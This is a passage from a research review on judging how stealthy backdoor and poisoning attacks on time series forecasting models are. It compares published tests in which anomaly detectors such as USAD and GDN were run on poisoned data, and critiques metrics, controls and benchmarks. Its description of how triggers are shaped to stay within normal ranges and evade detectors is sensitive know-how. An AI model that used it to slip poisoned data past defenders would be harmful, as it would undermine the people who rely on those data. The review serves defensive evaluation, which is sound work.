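To compute an F1 score, Deng and Hooi set the threshold at the highest score on clean validation data, so the detector flags a time step only if it scores higher than anything in that data. This keeps false alarms low but misses subtle changes. *Edge Conditional Node Update Graph Neural Network* (2024) uses GDN's scoring method but searches for the threshold that gives the highest F1 score. Audibert and colleagues also report the best F1 score over all the thresholds they tried. Both searches require the correct labels, which a defender does not have.

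In the worked example, suppose the threshold is the highest error on clean validation data, and that error was 10. The detector then flags nothing, and its F1 score is 0. A tester who knows which readings were altered could lower the threshold to 5, which flags three altered readings and two clean ones and gives an F1 score of 0.67. The AUC is 0.71 in both cases. Lin and colleagues report an F1 score of 0 for USAD on four of five data sets, which could therefore come from the threshold alone.

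Xiang and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the AUC and the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%. Guessing at random would catch 5% of the poison at that setting.

### Controls

A detector can score near chance because the poison is well hidden, or because the detector does not work on that data. A positive control helps tell these apart. For their control, Xiang and colleagues shifted the readings at the positions of their trigger by three standard deviations and ran the same detectors, which gave AUCs from 0.63 to 1.00. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a positive control.

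Where the control's AUC was only 0.63, a near-chance score for a subtle trigger is weak evidence that the trigger is well hidden. Even a high AUC on the control isn't always enough. On exchange-rate data, GDN had an AUC of 0.94 on the control but caught only 4.4% of it at a 5% false positive rate, slightly less than guessing would. A shift of three standard deviations is also 15 times the limit that Lin and colleagues put on their triggers. Testers could use several shifts, starting near the size of the real trigger, to find the smallest change each detector can detect.

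The test of BackTime needs another control, because BackTime poisons the moments that a clean forecasting model predicts worst. GDN also works by forecasting, so it may give those moments high scores even in the unaltered data. An AUC of 0.6 could then come partly from the attacker's choice of moments. The tester could check this by running GDN on the unaltered series with the same labels and seeing whether the AUC is already above 0.5.

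### The clean reference

Detectors like USAD and GDN need examples of normal data to learn from. Lin and colleagues use the test set for this, as do Liu and colleagues. If the split follows time order, as is usual, a detector for PEMS03 learns from the last 18 days and then scores the first 55. Traffic may change between the two periods because of holidays, roadworks or the weather. Such changes raise the errors on both clean and poisoned data and tend to pull the AUC towards 0.5. Xiang and colleagues instead train on clean data from before the test period and score altered data from within it.

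Even with this mismatch in time, the detector in the test has clean data from the same sensors, which a real defender may lack. A city that has received a poisoned traffic file may have no other data from those sensors, or no way of knowing whether its other data is clean. Clean data was hard to find even at Orange, where nobody was tampering with it. Audibert and colleagues had unexpected difficulty finding a continuous period without too many anomalies, and settled for 32 "mainly normal" days.

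A defender could train the detector on the suspect file itself, but the detector might then learn to treat the poison as normal. Audibert and colleagues tested how impure training data affects USAD by adding random noise to some of the time points. Performance held up with noise in 5% of them, slipped at 10% and fell sharply at 30%. BackTime can alter up to a third of the time steps, and its target pattern has the same shape every time, which should make it easier for an autoencoder to learn than random noise.

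Obioma and colleagues measured how much poison gets into a reference built from the suspect file. They compared each altered stretch with the same channel at the same time of day on other days. Between 50% and 72% of these comparison stretches overlapped with another altered stretch. At the comparison times, the correlation between the attacked channels was 0.10 in the clean PEMS03 series and 0.48 after BackTime poisoned it, so the altered stretches stood out less.

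Of the defences that Nguyen and colleagues adapted, all those that gave partial protection, such as retraining the finished model, also required clean examples. A test that supplies clean reference data makes the poison easier to detect. If USAD or GDN still cannot find it, the same detector will probably do no better for a defender who has no clean data. If the detector does find the poison, its success may depend on clean data that the defender does not have.

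## What have these tests found for attacks on forecasting models?

Three research groups have run USAD or GDN on data poisoned for forecasting models. Each group was proposing its own attack and concluded that the attack was hard to detect. Their scores varied, however, and BackTime, the only attack all three groups tested, was noticeably easier to detect in one of the later tests than in the original.

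### BackTime in the original test

Lin and colleagues ran the first test in 2024, on five data sets. They trained two detectors, USAD and GDN, on the clean test set. USAD's AUC ranged from 0.498 to 0.539 and GDN's from 0.527 to 0.645.

USAD did little better than guessing, but GDN's best result shows that the poison left a detectable trace. If the scores of poisoned and clean steps both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.645 would catch about 13% of the poisoned steps at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 5% for guessing. A detector with an AUC of 0.539 would catch about 7%.

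Even a detector that finds only 13% of the altered steps can raise many correct alarms when there is a lot of poison. A training set the size of PEMS03's would have about 470 altered stretches of 11 steps each. If every altered step counted as poison, the detector would raise roughly 680 correct alarms and 530 false ones. More than half of the alarms would be correct, compared with a third if alarms were raised at random. The defender would still have to judge the flagged stretches by eye to tell the correct alarms from the false ones.

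GDN may also have succeeded partly because the attacker chose badly forecast moments. Lin and colleagues report no score for the same moments in the unaltered data, so it is unclear how much of GDN's 0.645 comes from the choice of moments rather than from the changes made to them.

### Why an F1 score of 0.5 is not chance

Lin and colleagues also report F1 scores, whose chance level depends on the share of poison. Suppose a share p of the steps is poisoned, and someone flags a share q of all steps at random. Precision is then p and recall is q, so

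F1 = 2pq / (p + q).

The score rises with q and peaks when the guesser flags everything, at 2p / (1 + p).

For BackTime, p is 0.33 if an altered stretch starts at 3% of the training steps (the default setting, according to Obioma and colleagues), the stretches never overlap and all 11 altered steps count as poisoned. Flagging everything then scores 2 × 0.33 / 1.33, or about 0.50. Changing the assumptions changes the result:

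| What counts as poisoned | Share poisoned | F1 from flagging everything | F1 from flagging a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 steps, no overlap | 33% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| All 11 steps, stretches placed at random | 28% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Trigger steps only, no overlap | 12% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Single readings, with 30% of channels attacked | 10% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The stretches also tend to cluster at certain times of day, because badly forecast moments do. Obioma and colleagues found that 85% of the stretches fell within the same sixth of the day in one case, BackTime's attack on a forecasting model called iTransformer using electricity data. This clustering can make stretches overlap more, which reduces the share of poisoned steps.

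Even if p is known to be 0.33, a detector could get an F1 score of 0.50 either by flagging every step regardless of the data or by flagging a third of the steps and being right about half of them. The second detector is better than chance, since guessing at the same rate would score only 0.33. Precision and recall are needed to tell the two apart.

USAD's F1 scores of zero on four of the five data sets are worse than guessing. If a third of the steps were poisoned, ten random flags would have a 98% chance of hitting at least one poisoned step. USAD's AUC was close to 0.5, so it did not systematically rank poisoned steps below clean ones. The threshold was probably so high that USAD flagged almost nothing, or only a few clean steps from one unusual stretch.

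### TDBA, with a delayed target pattern

Liu and colleagues published the next test in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. Their attack, TDBA, lets the target pattern appear after a delay that can differ from channel to channel. It comes in two versions. TDBA-GCN adapts BackTime's method of generating triggers, and TDBA-Inv runs a forecasting model in reverse, from the target pattern back to a history that might have come before it. They ran USAD on both versions and on BackTime, using three sets of traffic data:

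| Data set | BackTime | TDBA-Inv | TDBA-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.531 |
| PEMS04 | 0.575 | 0.495 | 0.496 |
| PEMS08 | 0.539 | 0.516 | 0.498 |

All of these AUCs are fairly close to 0.5, so they could be due to chance. The four steps of a trigger probably get similar scores, so it is safer to count each trigger as one observation. PEMS03 has about 470 triggers, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.026. All three PEMS03 scores are at or just beyond that margin, and the differences between them are not meaningful. PEMS04 is a shorter series with a margin of about ±0.03, so BackTime's 0.575 there is clearly better than guessing. It is also the only score in the table that differs much from those of the other attacks.

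Part of that difference may come from the labels, which treat steps with a target pattern as clean. BackTime's pattern fills the seven steps after the trigger. TDBA's pattern starts up to five steps later, depending on the channel, so it affects about 12 steps across all the attacked channels. If the altered stretches never overlap, steps containing part of a target pattern make up 24% of the data labeled clean for BackTime and 41% for TDBA.

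This could lower TDBA's score even if its triggers were as visible as BackTime's. For example, trigger steps might outscore untouched steps in 55% of pairs but outscore steps with a target pattern in only 40%, because the pattern is a larger change. The AUC would then be 0.24 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.55 = 0.51 for BackTime and 0.41 × 0.40 + 0.59 × 0.55 = 0.49 for TDBA. The 55% and 40% are assumed for illustration. A gap of 0.02 would not explain the whole difference on PEMS04, but it is as large as some of the other differences in the table.

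Liu and colleagues tested how well TDBA works on five data sets but report detector scores for only three. One of the two left out is weather data, where TDBA had its most striking success. On that data, the forecasts of models poisoned with TDBA-Inv missed the target pattern by 3.48 on average, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. It is unknown whether USAD would have detected the poison there. Liu and colleagues also changed one function in the trigger generator to make the triggers smoother and stealthier, but they report no detector score for the older version.

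TDBA's success rate also affects how much its low scores mean. Obioma and colleagues measured how often a forecast ended up closer to the attacker's target than to what really happened, with and without the trigger. For BackTime, averaged over five data sets and six forecasting models, the trigger raised the rate from 15% to 80%. For TDBA, it raised the rate from 36% to 54%, a gain of 18.5 percentage points. In models trained on clean data, TDBA's trigger raised the rate by 20.7 points. On this measure, training on TDBA's poisoned data did not make the models more responsive to its trigger than training on clean data did.

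Liu and colleagues found TDBA more accurate than BackTime at hitting its target, which conflicts with Obioma's result on how strong TDBA is. The two papers used different measures and partly different forecasting models. If Obioma's result is more reliable, TDBA's low AUCs are less impressive than they look.

### BadTime and a rival's test of BackTime

The October 2026 version of BadTime contains the most informative test so far. Xiang and colleagues ran both detectors, and included their control, the shift of three standard deviations, on six data sets. Four of these have names beginning with ETT and hold readings from electricity transformers, taken hourly (h) or every 15 minutes (m). The other two hold weather measurements and currency exchange rates.

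The poison from both attacks depends on the forecasting model, so the figures below are averages over six models. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | Data set | BackTime | BadTime | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | ETTh1 | 0.638 (9.8%) | 0.505 (5.2%) | 0.884 (38.2%) |
| USAD | ETTh2 | 0.701 (8.5%) | 0.482 (4.5%) | 0.941 (46.1%) |
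| USAD | ETTm1 | 0.630 (10.8%) | 0.581 (8.0%) | 0.762 (25.4%) |
| USAD | ETTm2 | 0.434 (4.8%) | 0.440 (4.9%) | 0.921 (44.7%) |
| USAD | Weather | 0.541 (6.1%) | 0.539 (6.0%) | 0.633 (20.5%) |
| USAD | Exchange | 0.456 (0.0%) | 0.487 (5.6%) | 0.835 (57.3%) |
| GDN | ETTh1 | 0.597 (5.4%) | 0.502 (5.0%) | 0.976 (85.8%) |
| GDN | ETTh2 | 0.801 (5.8%) | 0.543 (4.8%) | 0.999 (99.9%) |
| GDN | ETTm1 | 0.643 (12.7%) | 0.509 (5.1%) | 0.742 (27.2%) |
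| GDN | ETTm2 | 0.641 (2.9%) | 0.632 (4.3%) | 1.000 (100%) |
| GDN | Weather | 0.577 (4.8%) | 0.555 (4.9%) | 0.909 (66.6%) |
| GDN | Exchange | 0.585 (0.0%) | 0.514 (5.8%) | 0.940 (4.4%) |

BadTime's average scores are closer to chance than BackTime's throughout, as Xiang and colleagues point out, but the size of this advantage varies a lot. On ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1, BackTime's AUCs range from about 0.60 to 0.80, while BadTime's are mostly near 0.5. The two attacks' scores differ by less than 0.01 on ETTm2 with either detector and on the weather data with USAD.

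The comparison is also uneven because only BackTime's test data contains the target pattern. Xiang and colleagues also used their default target for BackTime, a hump 52 steps long. The pattern in the original attack was only seven steps long, which gives a detector far less to find.

BadTime's score therefore shows whether a monitor watching live sensor readings would notice someone setting off the backdoor, while BackTime's score is closer to the result of inspecting a poisoned file. An attacker who sets off the backdoor adds only the trigger, so for a fair comparison of live monitoring, the testers could have left the target pattern out of BackTime's series as well.

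BackTime also hardly worked under these conditions. Its designers built it for 12-step forecasts, but the models here forecast 96 steps. With the trigger present, Xiang and colleagues measured an average distance between the forecasts and the target pattern of 0.67 for BackTime and 0.29 for BadTime. The distance for unpoisoned models was 0.72, so BackTime moved the forecasts only slightly. The test shows that a version of BackTime stretched to fit long forecasts is both visible and weak, but it provides little evidence about the original attack on short ones.

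BadTime's own result is more impressive, because the attack succeeded and was still hard to detect. Its trigger overwrites 14 readings in each of two channels. Xiang and colleagues keep it inconspicuous by starting from real stretches of the data and penalising sudden jumps and values outside the channel's historical range. USAD and GDN flag departures from normal data, so a trigger made from normal data can escape them even when it is not especially small.

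### When the AUC and the true positive rate disagree

GDN's results for BackTime show that a detector can have a high AUC and still catch little of the poison at a low false positive rate. On ETTh2, its AUC was 0.801, the highest for either attack. If the scores for clean and poisoned data followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would catch about a third of the poison at a 5% false positive rate. GDN caught 5.8%, when guessing would catch 5%. On ETTm1, it caught 12.7%, although its AUC was only 0.643.

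GDN's high AUC must come from further down the ranking. Up to a false positive rate of 5%, it catches at most 5.8% of the poison, so that range adds almost nothing to the AUC. To reach 0.801 overall, GDN must catch at least 66% of the poison by the time it has wrongly flagged half of the clean data. BackTime's altered steps therefore mostly score higher than a typical clean step but lower than the oddest clean ones, so someone checking the highest scores first would find unusual clean data before most of the poison.

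Which measure matters more depends on the claim. A defender who has to investigate every alarm would find GDN almost useless on ETTh2. But an AUC of 0.80 shows that the detector can tell poisoned data from clean data better than chance.

The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. GDN's AUC was 0.464, slightly worse than guessing, on the exchange-rate data when the attacker had prepared BadTime's trigger for a forecasting model called Autoformer. Yet GDN caught 8.2% of the triggered data at the 5% setting. It caught 9.7% when the model was Mamba and only 1.1% when it was TimesNet. The average of 5.8% hides these differences, which matter because a real victim faces one attack on one model.

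An AUC well below 0.5, like one well above it, means that the poisoned and clean data differ. USAD's AUC for BackTime on ETTm2 was 0.434, so it usually rated the poisoned steps as more normal than the clean ones. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.566, but a defender would need labelled examples to know which direction to use.

A near-chance result on triggered data is convincing only when the same detector reliably catches the control. On ETTh2, GDN caught 99.9% of the control and 4.8% of BadTime's triggered data, so the detector works well on that dataset and the trigger evades it. GDN's result on the exchange-rate data and USAD's on the weather data are much weaker evidence, because both detectors did poorly on the control there. On the exchange-rate data, GDN caught a smaller share of the control than of the triggered data.

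### Attacks without comparable scores

Two other attacks on forecasting models, IFBA and DEBA-MTS, appeared in IEEE journals in 2026. According to Obioma and colleagues, IFBA uses the frequencies in the data to choose which channels and times to poison, and adapts each trigger to the readings around it. DEBA-MTS chooses channels and segments by how well an autoencoder rebuilds them, then applies a fixed trigger and BackTime's target pattern. The researchers ran both attacks on five data sets and found them effective. With a forecasting model called FEDformer, adding the trigger made forecasts follow the attacker's target more often, by 58 to 96 percentage points for IFBA and 60 to nearly 100 for DEBA-MTS. Obioma and colleagues do not report USAD or GDN scores for either attack.

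A test of DEBA-MTS with USAD would first have to score the attack's chosen segments in the clean data, because DEBA-MTS chooses them by nearly the same quantity that USAD measures, which is how badly autoencoders rebuild the data. USAD may give badly rebuilt segments high scores before anyone alters them, and the AUC could start below 0.5 if the attack picks well rebuilt ones. IFBA varies its trigger, which might defeat a search for repeated patterns, but USAD and GDN make no such search, so they would not measure that benefit.

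Researchers have studied backdoors in time series classifiers for longer than in forecasting models, but they offer a different kind of evidence for stealth. Xiang and colleagues review seven such attacks and describe how several aim to be inconspicuous, but they give no detector scores. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* introduced one of the seven, TSBA, and evaluated its triggers by their size and by looking at plots. Another, TimeTrojan, puts its trigger at the time steps where the classifier is most sensitive. Liu and colleagues call its changes imperceptible but also give no detector score.

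Other work on classifiers focuses mainly on making the attack succeed. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that early attacks borrowed triggers from computer vision that do not suit time series, and that later attacks need a lot of computation to generate triggers. Its own attack, FreqBack, shapes the trigger around the frequencies the classifier responds to.

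Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, consider an attacker who cannot access the victim's training data. The attacker builds a substitute data set from unrelated series and uses it to continue training the finished model. They report that the attack works while the model stays accurate on clean data. Because the victim's own data contains no poison, running an anomaly detector on it would not reveal the attack.

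Even if these researchers had used USAD and GDN, their scores would not be directly comparable with those for forecasting. A classifier's labels are separate from its data, so the poisoned series needs to contain only a trigger, which leaves less for the detector to find. However, the false label is a clue that forecasting data does not offer. A healthy-looking heartbeat labeled as diseased is suspicious, but a detector that sees only the heartbeat's shape will miss the mismatch.

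### The results side by side

| Attack | Tested by | Data sets | Detector | AUC | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | Lin and colleagues | 5 | USAD | 0.498 to 0.539 | F1 of 0 on four data sets |
| BackTime | Lin and colleagues | 5 | GDN | 0.527 to 0.645 | |
| BackTime | Liu and colleagues | 3 | USAD | 0.528 to 0.575 | |
| TDBA, both versions | Liu and colleagues | 3 | USAD | 0.495 to 0.531 | |
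| BackTime | Xiang and colleagues | 6 | USAD | 0.434 to 0.701 | True positive rate 0% to 10.8% |
| BackTime | Xiang and colleagues | 6 | GDN | 0.577 to 0.801 | True positive rate 0% to 12.7% |
| BadTime | Xiang and colleagues | 6 | USAD | 0.440 to 0.581 | True positive rate 4.5% to 8.0% |
| BadTime | Xiang and colleagues | 6 | GDN | 0.502 to 0.632 | True positive rate 4.3% to 5.8% |
| Three-standard-deviation shift | Xiang and colleagues | 6 | USAD | 0.633 to 0.941 | True positive rate 20.5% to 57.3% |
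| Three-standard-deviation shift | Xiang and colleagues | 6 | GDN | 0.742 to 1.000 | True positive rate 4.4% to 100% |

The true positive rates are all at a 5% false positive rate.

BackTime's highest AUC rises from 0.645 in its designers' test to 0.801 in Xiang and colleagues' test. The longer target pattern is one likely reason. The number of channels may be another, at least for GDN, because its score depends only on the channel with the largest error. The transformer data has only seven channels. If each had an unusually large error in 1% of time steps, independently of the others, at least one channel would have such an error in about 7% of time steps, compared with 97% for PEMS03. Errors caused by poison in one channel would therefore be easier to distinguish from natural noise.

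The people who designed TDBA and BadTime produced all the scores for these attacks. The scores may be correct, but designers choose the data sets, labels and detector settings, and they have little reason to keep looking for a setting that would detect their own attack. They also have a reason to want the older attack to look worse.

Obioma and colleagues are well placed to run a more neutral test because they have already poisoned the same five data sets with BackTime, TDBA, IFBA and DEBA-MTS. Their own method, which looks for repeated target patterns, found nearly all the channels that each attack had altered. Running USAD and GDN on those files, with the same labels for every attack and the unaltered series as a baseline, would make the scores comparable for the first time. They would have an interest in the result too, since their own method would look better if the standard detectors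 did poorly.

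## How reliable are the detectors used in the test?

We would learn little from even a neutral test if USAD and GDN cannot find subtle changes, because almost any poison would then pass. Both detectors became known for their results on public benchmarks, which are collections of time series with the anomalies already marked. Since 2020, several audits have found serious faults in these benchmarks and in how researchers score detectors on them.

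### Benchmarks full of obvious anomalies

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular benchmarks from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a research group that recorded server measurements. They searched for the anomalies with a single line of basic code, which in most cases checked whether a reading jumped unusually far from the one before. This worked on 316 of the 367 Yahoo series, or 86%. They tuned the line to each series using the correct answers, so it is not a usable detector, but it shows how obvious the anomalies were. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomalous values differed from the rest by orders of magnitude.

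Many of the labels were also wrong or arbitrary. A series of New York taxi demand has five labeled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a day of street protests. A detector that found only those seven would score zero on this series, even though it was working well.

GDN's original benchmarks used data from a water treatment plant (SWaT) and a water distribution system (WADI). *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (Pinet, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 audit, *TimeSeAD*, judged both datasets unsuitable for testing multivariate detectors, partly because normal behaviour changes between the training and test periods.

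Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon the old benchmarks, but many still use them. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls the server data, two NASA data sets and a set from eBay the "canonical" suite. Wu and Keogh's replacement, the UCR archive, has 250 series, some with anomalies made to look natural. For one, they took the footsteps of a person with a limp and replaced a single right step with a left one. That is much closer to what a careful attacker does, but every series in the archive has only one channel.

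### How point adjustment rewards guessing

Many papers also used a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any point in it. The reasoning is that one alarm during a fault may be enough for an engineer to react.

The ten traffic readings used earlier show the effect. Readings 5 to 8 were altered, and a threshold of 7.5 flags readings 8 and 10:

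| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | | | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Flagged | | | | | | | | yes | | yes |
| Flagged after adjustment | | | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | | yes |

Before adjustment, one of the two flags is correct and the detector finds one of the four altered readings, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.25 and the F1 score is 0.33. After adjustment, four of five flags are correct and recall is 1, so the F1 score rises to 0.89.

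If someone flags two of the ten readings at random, there are 45 possible pairs. In 24 of them, exactly one reading is altered, and the adjusted F1 score is again 0.89. In six pairs both are altered, which gives a perfect adjusted score, and in the other 15 neither is, which gives zero. The average is 0.61 with adjustment and 0.27 without it. The adjustment counts one lucky hit as if the whole altered stretch had been flagged, while a false alarm still counts only once.

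Random guessing scores even higher when anomalies are longer. If anomalies come in stretches of 100 steps and fill a tenth of the data, a detector that flags 3% of all steps at random will flag at least one step in about 95% of the stretches. Its F1 score is about 0.86 with adjustment and 0.05 without.

Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed in theory and by experiment that random scores could match the best published detectors under point adjustment. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports adjusted F1 scores, but alongside unadjusted scores and a stricter version that requires the detector to find a minimum share of each anomalous stretch. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a newer detector, does not use point adjustment.

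The rule does not affect the AUCs in the poisoning studies, but it matters because it helped build the reputation of detectors such as USAD. According to *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), USAD's original paper was one of those that spread the practice.

### Neural networks against simple methods

Sarfraz and colleagues compared published neural networks with much simpler methods. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find a few combinations of channels that account for most of the variation in clean data. It rebuilds each time step from those combinations and uses the error as the anomaly score. An even simpler method needs no training. Its score for each time step is the square root of the sum of the squared readings.

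| Method | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, plain | WADI, adjusted | WADI, plain | Servers, adjusted | Servers, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.080 |
| USAD | 0.827 | 0.772 | 0.375 | 0.279 | 0.841 | 0.426 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 | 0.929 | 0.526 |
| Size of the readings | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.353 | 0.281 | 0.799 | 0.404 |
| PCA error | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 | 0.921 | 0.572 |

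These are F1 scores, with every method given its best threshold. With point adjustment, random guessing beats USAD on all three data sets and GDN on two. Without it, both detectors are clearly better than guessing, but PCA beats them on every data set. USAD does about as well as just measuring the size of the readings, so its good score on SWaT is no evidence that it can find anything subtle.

Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a linear model to copy GDN's output. On SWaT, the copy's F1 score was 0.808, compared with 0.810 for GDN. A linear model could therefore find the anomalies nearly as well as GDN, whatever GDN had learned about the relations between sensors.

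Neural networks did better in a larger comparison. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos (2024) ran 40 detectors on TSB-AD, their benchmark of 1,070 series that they had checked for faulty labels. On series with several channels, a convolutional network came first, PCA third and USAD fifth. Simple statistical methods took most of the top places on single-channel series. USAD is therefore a respectable choice by the field's low standards.

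### Anomalies that USAD misses

*mTSBench* (Zhou, Brif and Lourentzou, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 344 multivariate series from 19 data sets. No detector did consistently well. The average AUC across the data sets was 0.69 for USAD and 0.70 for PCA. The comparison did not include GDN.

On six of the data sets, USAD's AUC was below 0.60:

| Data set | USAD | PCA | Best of 24 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
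| Occupancy (a smart building) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SWAN-SF (solar weather) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 (network security) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| SMAP (a spacecraft) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Daphnet (a health data set) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| SVDB (a health data set) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

USAD had an AUC of only 0.55 on the anomalies in the Occupancy data, which nobody had hidden on purpose. A one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around normal data, scored 0.96. If someone had planted these anomalies and tested them only with USAD, the result would have looked like good evidence that they were hidden. Another detector might therefore easily find BackTime's poison, even though USAD scored near chance on it in the original test.

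Choosing a better detector in advance is hard. The best scores in the table come from at least five different methods, and a method that does best on one data set can do badly on another. Robust PCA scored 0.87 on SWAN-SF but 0.32 on the water quality data set GECCO. Using the labels to pick the best detector for each series gives an average AUC of 0.811, compared with 0.613 for picking one at random. The best of three automatic selection methods scored 0.672, which is worse than always using PCA (0.697).

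A defender has no labels and so cannot avoid that problem, but researchers who plant the poison themselves know where it is. They could run all 24 detectors and report the highest AUC, which would be a much harder test to pass than USAD alone.

They would have to allow for luck, though. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran meaningless detectors on the UCR archive and checked how often their AUC reached 90% of the best real detector's. A single attempt reached that level on 4% of the series, and the best of 41 attempts reached it on 60%. Luck has such a large effect there because each series has only one anomaly, which makes the AUC vary widely from run to run. The AUC varies far less on a poisoned file with 470 triggers. With the margin of error of ±0.026 given earlier for PEMS03, the best of 24 independent guessers would score about 0.53, so a best score of 0.60 would be a real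 trace of the poison.

### Newer detectors and foundation models

Time series foundation models are large models pre-trained on many series, so they can work on new data with little or no further training. In Liu and Paparrizos's comparison, two of them, TimesFM and Chronos, ranked first and third at finding single anomalous points. They did poorly on longer anomalies, which Liu and Paparrizos attribute mostly to the models forecasting one value at a time from a limited number of recent readings. Once an anomaly fills those readings, the next anomalous reading may look like a natural continuation. This suggests the models would struggle to find an altered stretch of 11 steps, although newer models may do better.

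Zhou and colleagues tested two detectors built on language models. The stronger one, OFA, had an average AUC of 0.64 across the data sets, ranging from 0.30 to 0.97. A foundation model's training data may also include the test data. If it includes the clean version of a public traffic data set, the model might detect poison in that data set that it would miss in a city's private file.

Researchers keep proposing detectors, and some now test them on better benchmarks. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), for example, tests a new autoencoder on TSB-AD. There is still no settled way to score detectors. Liu and Paparrizos recommend a measure called VUS-PR, which covers all thresholds and gives some credit for near misses at the edges of an anomaly. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that widening the margin for near misses can raise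 a score by chance alone, and corrects for this by comparing the score with that of a random detector. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that "it remains unclear which methods perform best", largely because of flawed evaluation.

### Small changes spread over many channels

For poisoning, the most important gap in these benchmarks is the kind of anomaly they contain. BackTime makes small changes in many channels at once. Pinet and colleagues checked whether eight widely used multivariate benchmarks contain any anomalies that a detector could find only by comparing channels.

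They compared each marked anomaly with the 300 normal time steps before it. They tested whether any channel moved more than three standard deviations from its recent average and, separately, whether the correlations between channels changed. Of the 373 anomalies long enough for both tests, none showed a change in correlation without a large move in at least one channel.

The first test is easy to pass by chance. Ten time steps across 38 channels give 380 readings, and if these were independent and normally distributed, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was more than three standard deviations from the mean. But Pinet and colleagues also measured the share of each anomaly's time steps that had an extreme reading. On six of the eight benchmarks, this share was 89% to 100% for at least half of the anomalies. With 38 channels, it would be about 10% by chance.

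SWaT and WADI were among the eight benchmarks, and all 49 of their long anomalies included a large move in a single channel. GDN's success on these two benchmarks therefore cannot show that it needed to model the links between channels. The large moves are consistent with Deng and Hooi's example of false flow readings that stayed within the sensor's normal range, because a value can be within that range and still be far from the sensor's average over the last 300 steps.

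The anomalies in the benchmarks are clearly far larger than BackTime's caps of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, although the caps are not strictly comparable with Pinet and colleagues' threshold because the two use different baselines. The control in the BadTime study is also more like those anomalies than like the poison. Neither the benchmarks nor the control shows that USAD or GDN can find small changes that are spread over many channels and stay within the normal range.

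Some detectors can find changes that are invisible in any single channel. Pinet and colleagues built an artificial series of nine channels that shared the same random noise, then altered some of them so that each altered channel kept its usual spread of values but no longer matched the others. They did this either by reversing the sign of the noise or by shifting the channel in time.

| Detector | AUC, shifted in time | AUC, noise reversed |
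|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder, all channels together | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| CrossAD, all channels together | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| CATCH | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Linear autoencoder, each channel separately | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| CrossAD, each channel separately | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A plain linear autoencoder beat both CrossAD and CATCH, two neural networks from 2025, even though CATCH was designed to use relations between channels. The artificial anomalies lasted 300 to 500 steps and broke a very strong relation, so poison in real traffic would be harder to find. Still, the result suggests that a linear model that processes all the channels together would be a useful addition to the stealthiness test, and it would take little compute.

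### Noise, settings and deception

Detectors can also fail because of small changes to the data that have nothing to do with the anomaly. Wu and Keogh gave two detectors an electrocardiogram with one obviously abnormal heartbeat, and both found it. They then added random noise to the recording. The older detector, which looks for the stretch least like any other, still gave the abnormal beat its highest score, but Telemanom, a neural network, scored a different place highest. This is a single example, but an attacker who can try different changes and watch the detector's score should be able to cause more errors than random noise does, and with smaller changes.

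A detector can also miss a change that looks normal, as GDN did with BadTime's triggers. Every detector that checked one channel at a time missed Pinet and colleagues' reversed noise, because each altered channel still had a normal range of values.

The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of detector. The linear autoencoder's AUC of 0.84 on reversed noise is an average over 16 combinations of settings, each run three times. The AUC was close to 1 when the compressed code had at least as many numbers as the window had time steps, but fell below 0.7 when the code was smaller. A tester who tried only a smaller code could easily conclude that nearly visible changes were well hidden.

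### A weak detector as a minimum bar

One defence of the test is that even a weak detector sets a minimum standard. If USAD can find the poison, the attack is not stealthy, and researchers can reject it without trying a better detector. This argument is fair and works well for crude attacks. GDN's high AUC for BackTime on one set of transformer data is evidence against stealth there, even if GDN is mediocre in general.

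A pass is useful only if the same detector, at the same settings, catches a positive control in the same data. The control should include the same kind of changes as the poison, such as small shifts across many channels.

mTSBench shows that the best detector on one data set may be among the worst on another, so a detector that is better overall won't necessarily find everything a weaker one finds. PCA may still catch an attack that USAD misses. Running several different kinds of detector would set a more meaningful minimum bar, and methods like PCA add very little computation.

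## What does a detector score near chance prove?

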